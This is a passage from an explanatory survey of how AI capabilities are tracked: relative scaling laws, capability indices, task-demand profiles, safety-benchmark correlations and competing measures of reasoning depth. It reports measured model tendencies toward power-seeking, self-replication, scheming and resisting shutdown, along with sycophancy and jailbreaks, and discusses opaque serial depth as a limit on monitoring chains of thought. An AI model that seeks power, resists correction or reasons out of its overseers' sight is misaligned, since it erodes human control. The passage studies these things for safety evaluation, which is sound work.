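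An early warning also requires measuring enough models. In the GPT-3 addition example, the 13-billion-parameter model's 8% accuracy was the only clear sign before the jump to 80%. And nobody can plot an ability they haven't thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get the game to discuss any topic.

### Comparing slopes with relative scaling laws

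In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested separate curves in a controlled experiment. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations each. CommonPile contains openly licensed text, DCLM contains filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with machine-written rephrasings. At each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes and used the best one to draw the curve.

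They compared the error on a group of interest, the "treatment", with the error on a baseline:

G(F) = E_treatment(F) / E_baseline(F) = γF^(Δβ)

If both errors follow the basic scaling law, γ reflects the initial gap and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the treatment's. When Δβ is negative, the treatment error falls faster, so a group that started behind catches up. When Δβ is positive, that group falls further behind, and when Δβ is zero, the ratio of the two errors stays the same. If a group starts with 20% more error and Δβ is −0.02, a hundred times the compute reduces the gap to about 9%.

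The formula leaves out the floor below which the loss cannot fall. If one kind of text is inherently harder to predict, its loss may flatten sooner, and Δβ would make models appear to learn it more slowly. Held and colleagues recommend treating the law as an empirical diagnostic, and they interpret a slope only if its sign is statistically significant.

They first applied it to MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects. Science, technology, engineering and maths served as the baseline, and the other subjects started behind but mostly caught up:

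| Training data | Humanities gap, 10^18 to 10^20 operations | Social sciences gap | Other subjects gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% to under 5% | 16% to under 5% | 19% to under 5% |
| DCLM | 21% to 12% | 8% to 2% | 4% to none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% to 4% | 9% to none | 8% to none |

English dialects didn't converge in the same way, and the overall loss curve would not have shown how they differed. Models improved on written English from every country, but with each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5% relative to American English, Singaporean English hardly changed, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English lost up to 0.8% and 0.9%. Across ten national collections of texts, models improved faster on English from countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of more than 0.8. On DCLM, the ranking of Canadian and Sri Lankan English reversed at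 about 3 × 10^19 operations, so a comparison at a smaller budget would have given the wrong ranking for larger models.

The third case used statements about AI risk that Anthropic had generated with language models. Held and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to answers that matched a risky tendency, such as wanting more computing power or objecting to being shut down. They grouped the statements into five clusters. Answers that favoured self-improvement, self-replication and influence over the world became likelier with compute on all three datasets. Answers that favoured scheming or incorrigibility (resistance to human control) stayed flat or became less likely. The table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute:

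| Training data | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

These figures offer little reassurance. Even the largest change is less than one percentage point over the whole experiment, and Meta used about 380,000 times more compute for its largest Llama 3 model than Held and colleagues used for any of theirs. The experiment also measured only agreement with written statements, and a model can agree that it wants power without being able to get it or ever trying to. None of the models had any post-training, whereas Steinhardt's argument about deception concerns models that train on rewards from human raters, so these results are barely relevant to it. The experiment does show that different tendencies can have different slopes under the same training, and that researchers can measure them with little compute.

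### Noise and the temptation to pick the alarming curve

The main objection to separate curves is that each one is noisy, so anyone with enough of them can find one that looks alarming. Anthropic's collection has 154 sets of statements. If none of the tendencies they test changed with scale, a test at the usual 5% significance level would still flag about eight of them, and about four of those would appear to rise.

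*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of research on AI scheming and compares it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues want scheming researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and state their theories more clearly.

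Their criticism applies more to striking single demonstrations than to curves. A curve at least includes the models that did nothing alarming, provided researchers choose the abilities and scoring rules in advance and publish every result. Held and colleagues reported the flat and falling curves along with the rising ones.

Some of the noise also comes from a test's format, which researchers can change. Held and colleagues compared three ways of scoring MMLU and calculated R², the share of the variation in loss that scale explains. When models saw the options and chose a letter, R² was only 0.28, though the best accuracy was 82.0%. When models didn't see the options and the test scored the full text of each answer, R² rose to 0.68 but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. Showing the options and scoring the letter together with the full answer gave an R² of 0.61 and an accuracy of 81.3%. The third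 format is a sensible compromise, but choosing formats because they give smooth curves could hide a real jump.

Combining related tests also reduces noise, which is why Held and colleagues put 28 of the 154 sets of statements into their five clusters. But averaging a cluster can hide one dangerous tendency among several harmless ones, just as loss can. The choice of clusters matters too. For example, the self-improvement cluster included a desire to become more intelligent against the wishes of one's creators, which could equally well count as incorrigibility.

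Researchers can also use test results to decide which tests belong together. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a few underlying skills explain performance across a wide range of benchmarks, including mathematics, instruction following and common-sense reasoning. If abilities are that closely correlated, a handful of curves might replace dozens. However, a statistical model can find only the skills that its benchmarks test, so curves from ordinary benchmarks could still miss deception or persuasion.

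## The case for a single index of general capability

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. A model that beats its predecessor at mathematics usually also beats it at coding, science questions and reading. If this holds widely enough, one number per model captures most of what dozens of separate curves would show, with less noise. If ten tests each have an independent error of 5 points, their average has an error of about 1.6. An index can also combine old, easy tests with new, hard ones, so it can track models over years in which any single test would go from impossible to solved.

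### A few dimensions behind many scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) aims to derive scaling laws without the cost of training new models. It collects the scores of 77 public pretrained models, from 21 families, on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming, then applies principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together account for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second gives more weight to maths and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

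Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore proposed two linked formulas:

S = θ × log F + ν

success on a new task = σ(w·S + b)

S is the model's position on the components and F is its training compute. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently each model family turns compute into capability. The weights w and the constant b are specific to each task, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Because S comes from test scores, an analyst can skip the first formula and find S for a model like GPT-4 without knowing its compute.

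Ruan and colleagues also tested their formula on agents, meaning models that have to act over many rounds to complete a task. They fitted it to weaker models and accurately predicted the scores of the top 10% on two collections of agent tasks. That was only three predictions, because the top 10% consisted of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other. The fitted formula gave programming scores a large weight.

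They also used only weaker models to predict when performance would rise sharply on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and these predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute. The curves, published in May 2024, also fitted 20 models that came out later. However, all of these forecasts used three components, so they are more direct evidence for describing each model with a few numbers than with one.

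### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, and models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this with item response theory, a family of models that Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* describes as linking unobservable traits to observed responses. It comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The basic formula is

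score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its index value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores change as capability passes difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Take model A with a capability of 140 and model B with 150. For model A on WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4), or −0.43, which gives a score of 39%. The same calculation gives the other three:

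| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (140) | 39% | 24% |
| Model B (150) | 59% | 72% |

The same ten points of capability look like a modest step on one test and a leap on the other.

The formula also works backwards. For a score p,

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α

If model A had taken only ARC-AGI and model B only WeirdML, their scores of 24% and 59% would still place them at 140 and 150. In practice nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so the fit estimates them together. This works if enough models have taken some of the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice does not settle whether ten points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

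Suppose a third model scores 59% on WeirdML but only 24% on ARC-AGI. The first score implies a capability of 150 and the second implies 140. The index must fall somewhere in between, so it will predict both scores wrongly. These errors, called residuals, reflect whatever the single number doesn't capture.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and say they chose it for simplicity. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their index explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. For models held out of the fit, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Part of that agreement is unsurprising, because index values and time horizons have both risen over the years and would correlate for that reason alone. But scores on single benchmarks have risen too, and most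 of them predicted time horizons less well.

### What the residuals contain

The residuals are partly systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index value predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the index's data, limited to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured only about half the variation. The second gave positive weight to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to understanding video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The paper calls this second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored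 highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

This second dimension was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. The analysis also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. Even so, the dimension separates tool use from advanced mathematics, and two models with equal index values can differ in their balance of the two, which matters for tracking tool use.

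Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why one dimension dominates. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. The difference matters most for abilities that developers don't deliberately train, which an index would probably track in the deep world but might not in the contingent one.

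One compromise is an index for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the estimated difficulty and slope of each benchmark but recalculates a model's capability from, say, its maths scores alone. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. These indices can reveal a sudden jump in one field, but not whether maths has improved faster than software engineering over several years, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index contained almost none, so the general index had tracked hacking ability only to the extent that it rose with other abilities.

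### Capability or just size?

Another objection is that the dominant dimension may be little more than a proxy for model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, asks when a benchmark score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. Scores on two maths tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If all the scores correlate equally, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

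Kearns examined open models' scores on 19 varied tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after subtracting the scores that parameter count predicted, so model size explains only part of the pattern. Some of the remainder could still reflect scale, since models of equal size can train on very different amounts of text.

In a standard statistical model of these scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns proposed a different model, in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, and which allows for measurement error. In that model, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%, and none dominated.

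The single dominant factor may have disappeared because the new model also converted the scores with a logistic curve, rather than because it separated out size. A version that used the logistic curve but did not separate out size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So whether benchmark data look one-dimensional seems to depend partly on how the analyst transforms the scores.

Kearns also tested how well each approach predicted scores on a task left out of the fit. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The thesis therefore gives good reason to doubt that a dominant factor measures only ability, but doesn't establish which model should replace that interpretation.

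### Eighteen dimensions instead of one

All the methods so far infer capabilities from differences between models. The ADeLe Team points out that this kind of analysis can't find an ability that every current model has, or that every model lacks, because the ability causes no differences in scores. This is a serious problem for early warning, because the analysis would miss a dangerous new ability until some models had it. The scale also depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's index value can shift slightly as other models are added, and Anthropic has discussed the same limitation in connection with its Mythos model.

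ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) starts from the tasks instead. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) chose 18 dimensions in advance. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. A written guide with examples defines levels from 0 to 5 and above on each dimension, and a language model used it to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In one classic puzzle, somebody moves a marble while Sally is away, and the reader must say where she will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

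A model's ability on a dimension is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 18 abilities form a profile. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues with four dimensions, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would suggest the opposite, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

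In the profiles of 15 models, different kinds of development raised different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning, abstraction and understanding of other minds were higher in models built to use long chains of thought, such as o1. A single index would show both kinds of progress as a rise in one score.

Zhou and colleagues also found that many benchmarks require abilities their designers never claimed to test. For instance, a reasoning test may depend heavily on specialised knowledge. This is another possible reason scores rise together, since tests with different names may partly measure the same thing.

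Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that profiles predict performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. The ADeLe Team's detailed results are a little more modest. They use AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. For GPT-4o, it was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. For the smallest Llama model, it was 0.73 on unfamiliar tasks.

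These predictions are good, but they concern individual questions, which an index of average scores wasn't designed to predict. The method beat predictors built from text embeddings (numerical summaries of a question's wording) and from fine-tuned language models, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Those results don't show how much 18 dimensions improve on one for tracking progress between generations. The profile also covers only capability, while *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities as well.

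### Which safety measures repeat general capability

If a general capability index already predicts a safety score, plotting that score separately adds little, and presenting its rise as progress on safety would be misleading. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to check for this problem. They built a capability score from the first principal component of 14 ordinary benchmarks. This component explained 71% of the variation among 22 chat models and 72% among 24 pretrained models. They then correlated the capability score with scores on safety tests, counting a correlation as positive if more capable models were safer.

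The table shows some of their results for chat models. The last column is 1 − r², where r is the correlation. It estimates the share of the variation in each safety score that general capability does not explain.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of hazardous biology knowledge | −0.87 | 24% |
| Rejecting common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 0.83 | 31% |
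| Moral judgement (ETHICS) | 0.80 | 36% |
| Not flattering or deferring to users | −0.73 | 47% |
| Refusing to assist cyberattacks (MITRE) | 0.55 | 70% |
| Not seeking power (MACHIAVELLI) | 0.46 | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous cases | 0.29 | 92% |
| Refusing direct requests about cybercrime | −0.07 | over 99% |

The scores in the top three rows mostly repeat general capability. The negative sign on hazardous knowledge means that more capable models are more dangerous in this respect, but the score is still redundant because it reliably gets worse as capability rises. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also got worse with capability, but the correlation was weaker. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, didn't improve with capability either. With only 22 models, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.42 to be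 distinguishable from zero, so the last two rows may show no relationship, and power-seeking barely meets that threshold.

Ren and colleagues concluded that TruthfulQA, despite its name, measures nothing meaningfully different from ordinary capability benchmarks. They suggest that more capable models may simply be better at recognising falsehoods, or may have seen the test during training. Plotting TruthfulQA scores could therefore give a misleading picture of deception.

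Post-training can also reverse the correlation between capability and a safety score. On the MITRE test, the correlation was −0.25 among pretrained models and 0.55 among chat models, so an index value alone would be a poor guide to whether a model refuses the test's requests.

Ren and colleagues still recommend measuring dangerous capabilities that rise with general capability. An index can suggest that hazardous knowledge is increasing, but finding out how much a particular model has requires testing for it directly.

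A separate curve is worth plotting when it contains information that the index lacks. A low correlation isn't enough to show this, because a test that produced random scores would also have a low correlation. The test must give consistent results too. Let ρ be its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that recurs when the same models take an equivalent test. If the index itself has little error, then

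new information = ρ − r²

Sycophancy scores have a correlation of −0.73 with the index, which therefore explains 53% of their variation (r² = 0.53). If the sycophancy test's reliability were 0.90, another 37% of the variation would be repeatable information missing from the index, easily enough to justify a separate curve. If its reliability were 0.60, only 7% would be, and the curve would mostly show general capability and noise.

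The new information should also hold for later models and predict something outside the test. Persuasion may meet this standard. If the two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues compared had nearly equal index values, the index would not have reflected the difference in how far each version moved people's opinions.

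## Reasoning depth: rival definitions and what they measure

Reasoning depth is an obvious candidate for a separate curve. Broadly, it is the number of steps a model can chain before it fails, where each step needs the result of the one before. But researchers measure at least four different things under that description: the number of facts a model can combine before it writes anything, the number of steps it can complete in a written chain of thought, the size of puzzle at which its accuracy collapses, and the length of computation its architecture permits between one written token and the next. The best models of late 2025 had a depth of two or three by the first measure, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had already passed 2,000 by the second, and ordinary open models reach several thousand by the last.

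### Facts combined without writing

A two-hop question requires two facts, and the first is needed to look up the second. One example asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it must answer immediately, it has to combine the facts internally, which is latent reasoning. A curve of latent depth would plot the share of multi-hop questions that each generation gets right this way, with a separate line for each number of hops.

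The example comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which tested models up to late 2025:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. Progress since GPT-4 has been large but not steady, as Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

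Models can answer some of these questions through shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name may appear near "United States" so often in training data that a model gives the right answer without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together there. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that performance fell to nearly a third when researchers removed such shortcuts. Greenblatt chose loosely related facts and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

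Gaps in knowledge are another confound. If a model can recall each of the two facts in a two-hop question 80% of the time, independently, it can answer at most 64% of such questions by reasoning, however well it combines facts. A fairer score counts only the questions for which the model can supply both facts separately. Even on those questions, models often fail to combine the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this failure through several years of research.

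The choice of facts can also change the comparison between models. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two hops, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, so the gap between them shrank from 29 points to one. How a model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

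Even "without writing" is hard to define. Greenblatt found that appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no reasoning, but the model can do extra computation while processing them. The scores in the table include this help. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

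A tester can put all the facts in the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on what the model already knows. Allen-Zhu (2025) did this in *Physics of Language Models* with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and, for each, named a new person born in the same year. It then asked for the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

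Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design for language models), trained on 1 trillion tokens, clearly beat guessing, scoring about 50%. Most of this advantage vanished when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt, although the same models could still find a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time. The second hop therefore caused the difficulty, not the longer prompt. Each of these runs cost roughly $100,000, and Allen-Zhu expects three hops to require still larger ones, so even the beginning of such a curve is expensive to plot.

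These models had no post-training and are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models can do. When Greenblatt put lookup tables in the prompt and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 completed two and three hops perfectly. But Allen-Zhu's experiment is also evidence against relying on loss. Every 8-billion-parameter model with a rival design, called a linear model, had lower loss on Wikipedia text than the standard Transformer but was worse at finding a stated birth year among 500 tokens of other text.

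Latent depth also affects how deeply a model can reason in writing. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that takes two hops per written step could reason twice as deep as one that takes a single hop, using a chain of the same length. Twenty written steps would then reach a depth of 40 instead of 20.

### The depth an architecture permits

A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can send results back to earlier ones only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of its next input. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, where people can read at least some of it.

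Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. They represent the model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and look for the longest path on which every operation has to wait for the one before. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the one with the shortest such path:

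depth = minimum over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The circuits can't be unreasonably large, because a giant table of every possible input and answer would need very little depth. The analyst finds opaque serial depth by marking the points where the model produces something readable, such as a token, and measuring only the paths between them.

Adding eight numbers, for instance, has a depth of three. Four pairs can be added at the same time, then two pairs of subtotals, then the last two subtotals. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, which is why width adds little depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

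depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the width raises it to only 5,400, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320.

A curve of this quantity would plot the depth of each new architecture against its release date. Depth has risen slowly among open models. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in ordinary text and has a depth above 17,000. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have depths within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have mostly extended reasoning by using longer chains of thought.

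Some new designs could break this trend. If a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens, each such step adds the depth of the whole network. A thousand steps would increase the depth in the example above from 5,160 to over 5 million. A looped Transformer, which runs the same layers several times, multiplies the depth by the number of loops.

Unlike the other three quantities, this one can be calculated before training, from only the architecture, the training recipe and the intended use. But it measures what a network could compute, not what it has learned to compute. By the formula, Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter Transformer has a depth of roughly 2,500 operations, yet it barely managed two hops. A hop takes many operations, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap illustrates Allen-Zhu's maxim that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything".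 Reinforcement learning has greatly improved reasoning without changing this depth.

The main confound is what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a block of text by revising all of it over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a depth 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate versions are readable. If they aren't, the depth is multiplied by roughly the number of passes, which is usually 12 to 16 but can reach 48. Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens as readable as long as they descend from ordinary language training, even if later training has made the chain of thought hard to follow. This makes the measure easy to apply, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the reasoning.

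Depth figures also depend on the counting method. The published depths are upper bounds, because nobody can check every possible circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave figures about 28% higher than calculations by hand. The comparison model for DiffusionGemma has a published depth of 21,235, above the supposed maximum of 17,000 for open models, presumably because the two papers count differently. A curve across generations would need one method throughout. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers of models with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

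### Steps completed in writing

Once a model can write down intermediate results, the limit is usually how reliably it can continue. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express this as a horizon, the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of making no mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently, and the model never repairs an error, the horizon for a success rate s is

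H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5. An accuracy of 99% per step then gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693. On a test of single steps, the more accurate model would score less than one percentage point higher, but it could complete tasks ten times as long. When accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

The experiment separates carrying out a plan from making one. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure is a failure of execution.

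In the first test, the models got one word per turn and had to give the new total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Larger models completed clearly more turns before making an error, although first-turn scores hardly differed. This is a good reason to plot how long a chain a model can complete, as well as its accuracy on single steps.

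Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered directly handled no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. These scores are from September 2025 and don't indicate how newer models would do, but they show how widely models of the same period can differ on this measure.

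However, the 2,176 additions need not happen one after another. As with the eight numbers above, a system could add the numbers in pairs, then add the subtotals the same way, and finish in 12 rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the work in a single turn could in theory run in parallel, and propose more strictly sequential tasks for the future. A curve of written depth should use such tasks, because otherwise a model could improve its score by finding a shallower route to the answer.

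Step counts also depend on how finely the tester divides the work. Checking a flight's price might be one step or ten. Splitting every step in two would double a model's apparent depth without any change in the model. Step counts are therefore comparable only within one task.

### When errors are not independent

The formula for the horizon is useful for intuition, but its assumptions fail in several ways. For one, accuracy per step doesn't stay constant. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. It persisted in models with more than 200 billion parameters, even though these were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors.

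Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This might be because their reinforcement learning rewards success on the task rather than a likely continuation of the text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context. Either way, a change in post-training can lengthen the horizon without making a model better at any single step.

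Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data badly. In their account, small inaccuracies build up as a model processes a long series of similar tokens, and the output goes wrong only when the total crosses a threshold. The general formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the noise and q for the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

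accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. It fitted well, with some deviations, for three models on most of eight tasks, such as reversing a list. It failed completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects.

The choice of formula matters even when two models have the same horizon. Suppose both have even odds of completing 100 steps, but one follows the constant-error formula and the other follows the threshold formula with q = 2:

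| Length of task | Constant error rate | Threshold formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 steps | 71% | 94% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 200 steps | 25% | 16% |
| 400 steps | 6% | 4% |

Someone who needed 99% reliability could trust the first model with a single step and the second with about 39. A curve of 50% horizons would show the two models as equal, but publishing accuracy at several lengths would reveal the difference.

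Models can repair their mistakes, so the real horizon may be longer than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues don't count such repairs in their main score. A score that counted them would be more realistic, but it would no longer measure accuracy per step.

### Why token counts mislead

Anyone with access to a chain of thought can count its tokens, but the count can misstate the depth of the reasoning. A long chain can contain repetition, abandoned attempts or checks on an answer the model already has. A model that combines two facts internally also needs fewer written steps than one that doesn't. The numbers from 1 to 300 in Greenblatt's prompts add hundreds of tokens but no reasoning steps.

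Longer chains don't reliably go with better answers, either. In *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding the best explanation for a set of observations, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 27.5% on long inputs when it answered directly, 85.8% with chains of three or four steps, and 33.3% with eight. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so the drop at eight steps doesn't show that the extra steps lowered accuracy. Chain length reflects difficulty, writing style and wasted effort as well as reasoning depth, and the counts alone can't separate them.

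Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. If a new generation solved the same problems with half the tokens, a curve of token counts would show reasoning depth falling even though the model had become more efficient. Token counts are still useful for measuring cost, and they can help show whether a model reached its token limit, which was one of the issues in the dispute over puzzles.

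### Puzzles and the collapse of accuracy

Puzzles of adjustable size offer a more controlled test. The tester keeps the rules the same, makes the puzzle larger, and records the size at which accuracy falls to nearly zero. A curve would plot that size across model generations. *ZebraLogic* (2025) used logic grid puzzles, which ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns, drinks and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M features has (N!)^M possible arrangements, which comes to 216 for three houses with three features and about 25 billion for five with five. Accuracy declined sharply as the puzzles grew.

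Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the best-known study of this kind, tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change places. In River Crossing, the player gets pairs of people across in a small boat without leaving anyone in forbidden company, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

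On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but every model's accuracy collapsed to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were far below their token limits. When the models were given the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might be facing fundamental barriers.

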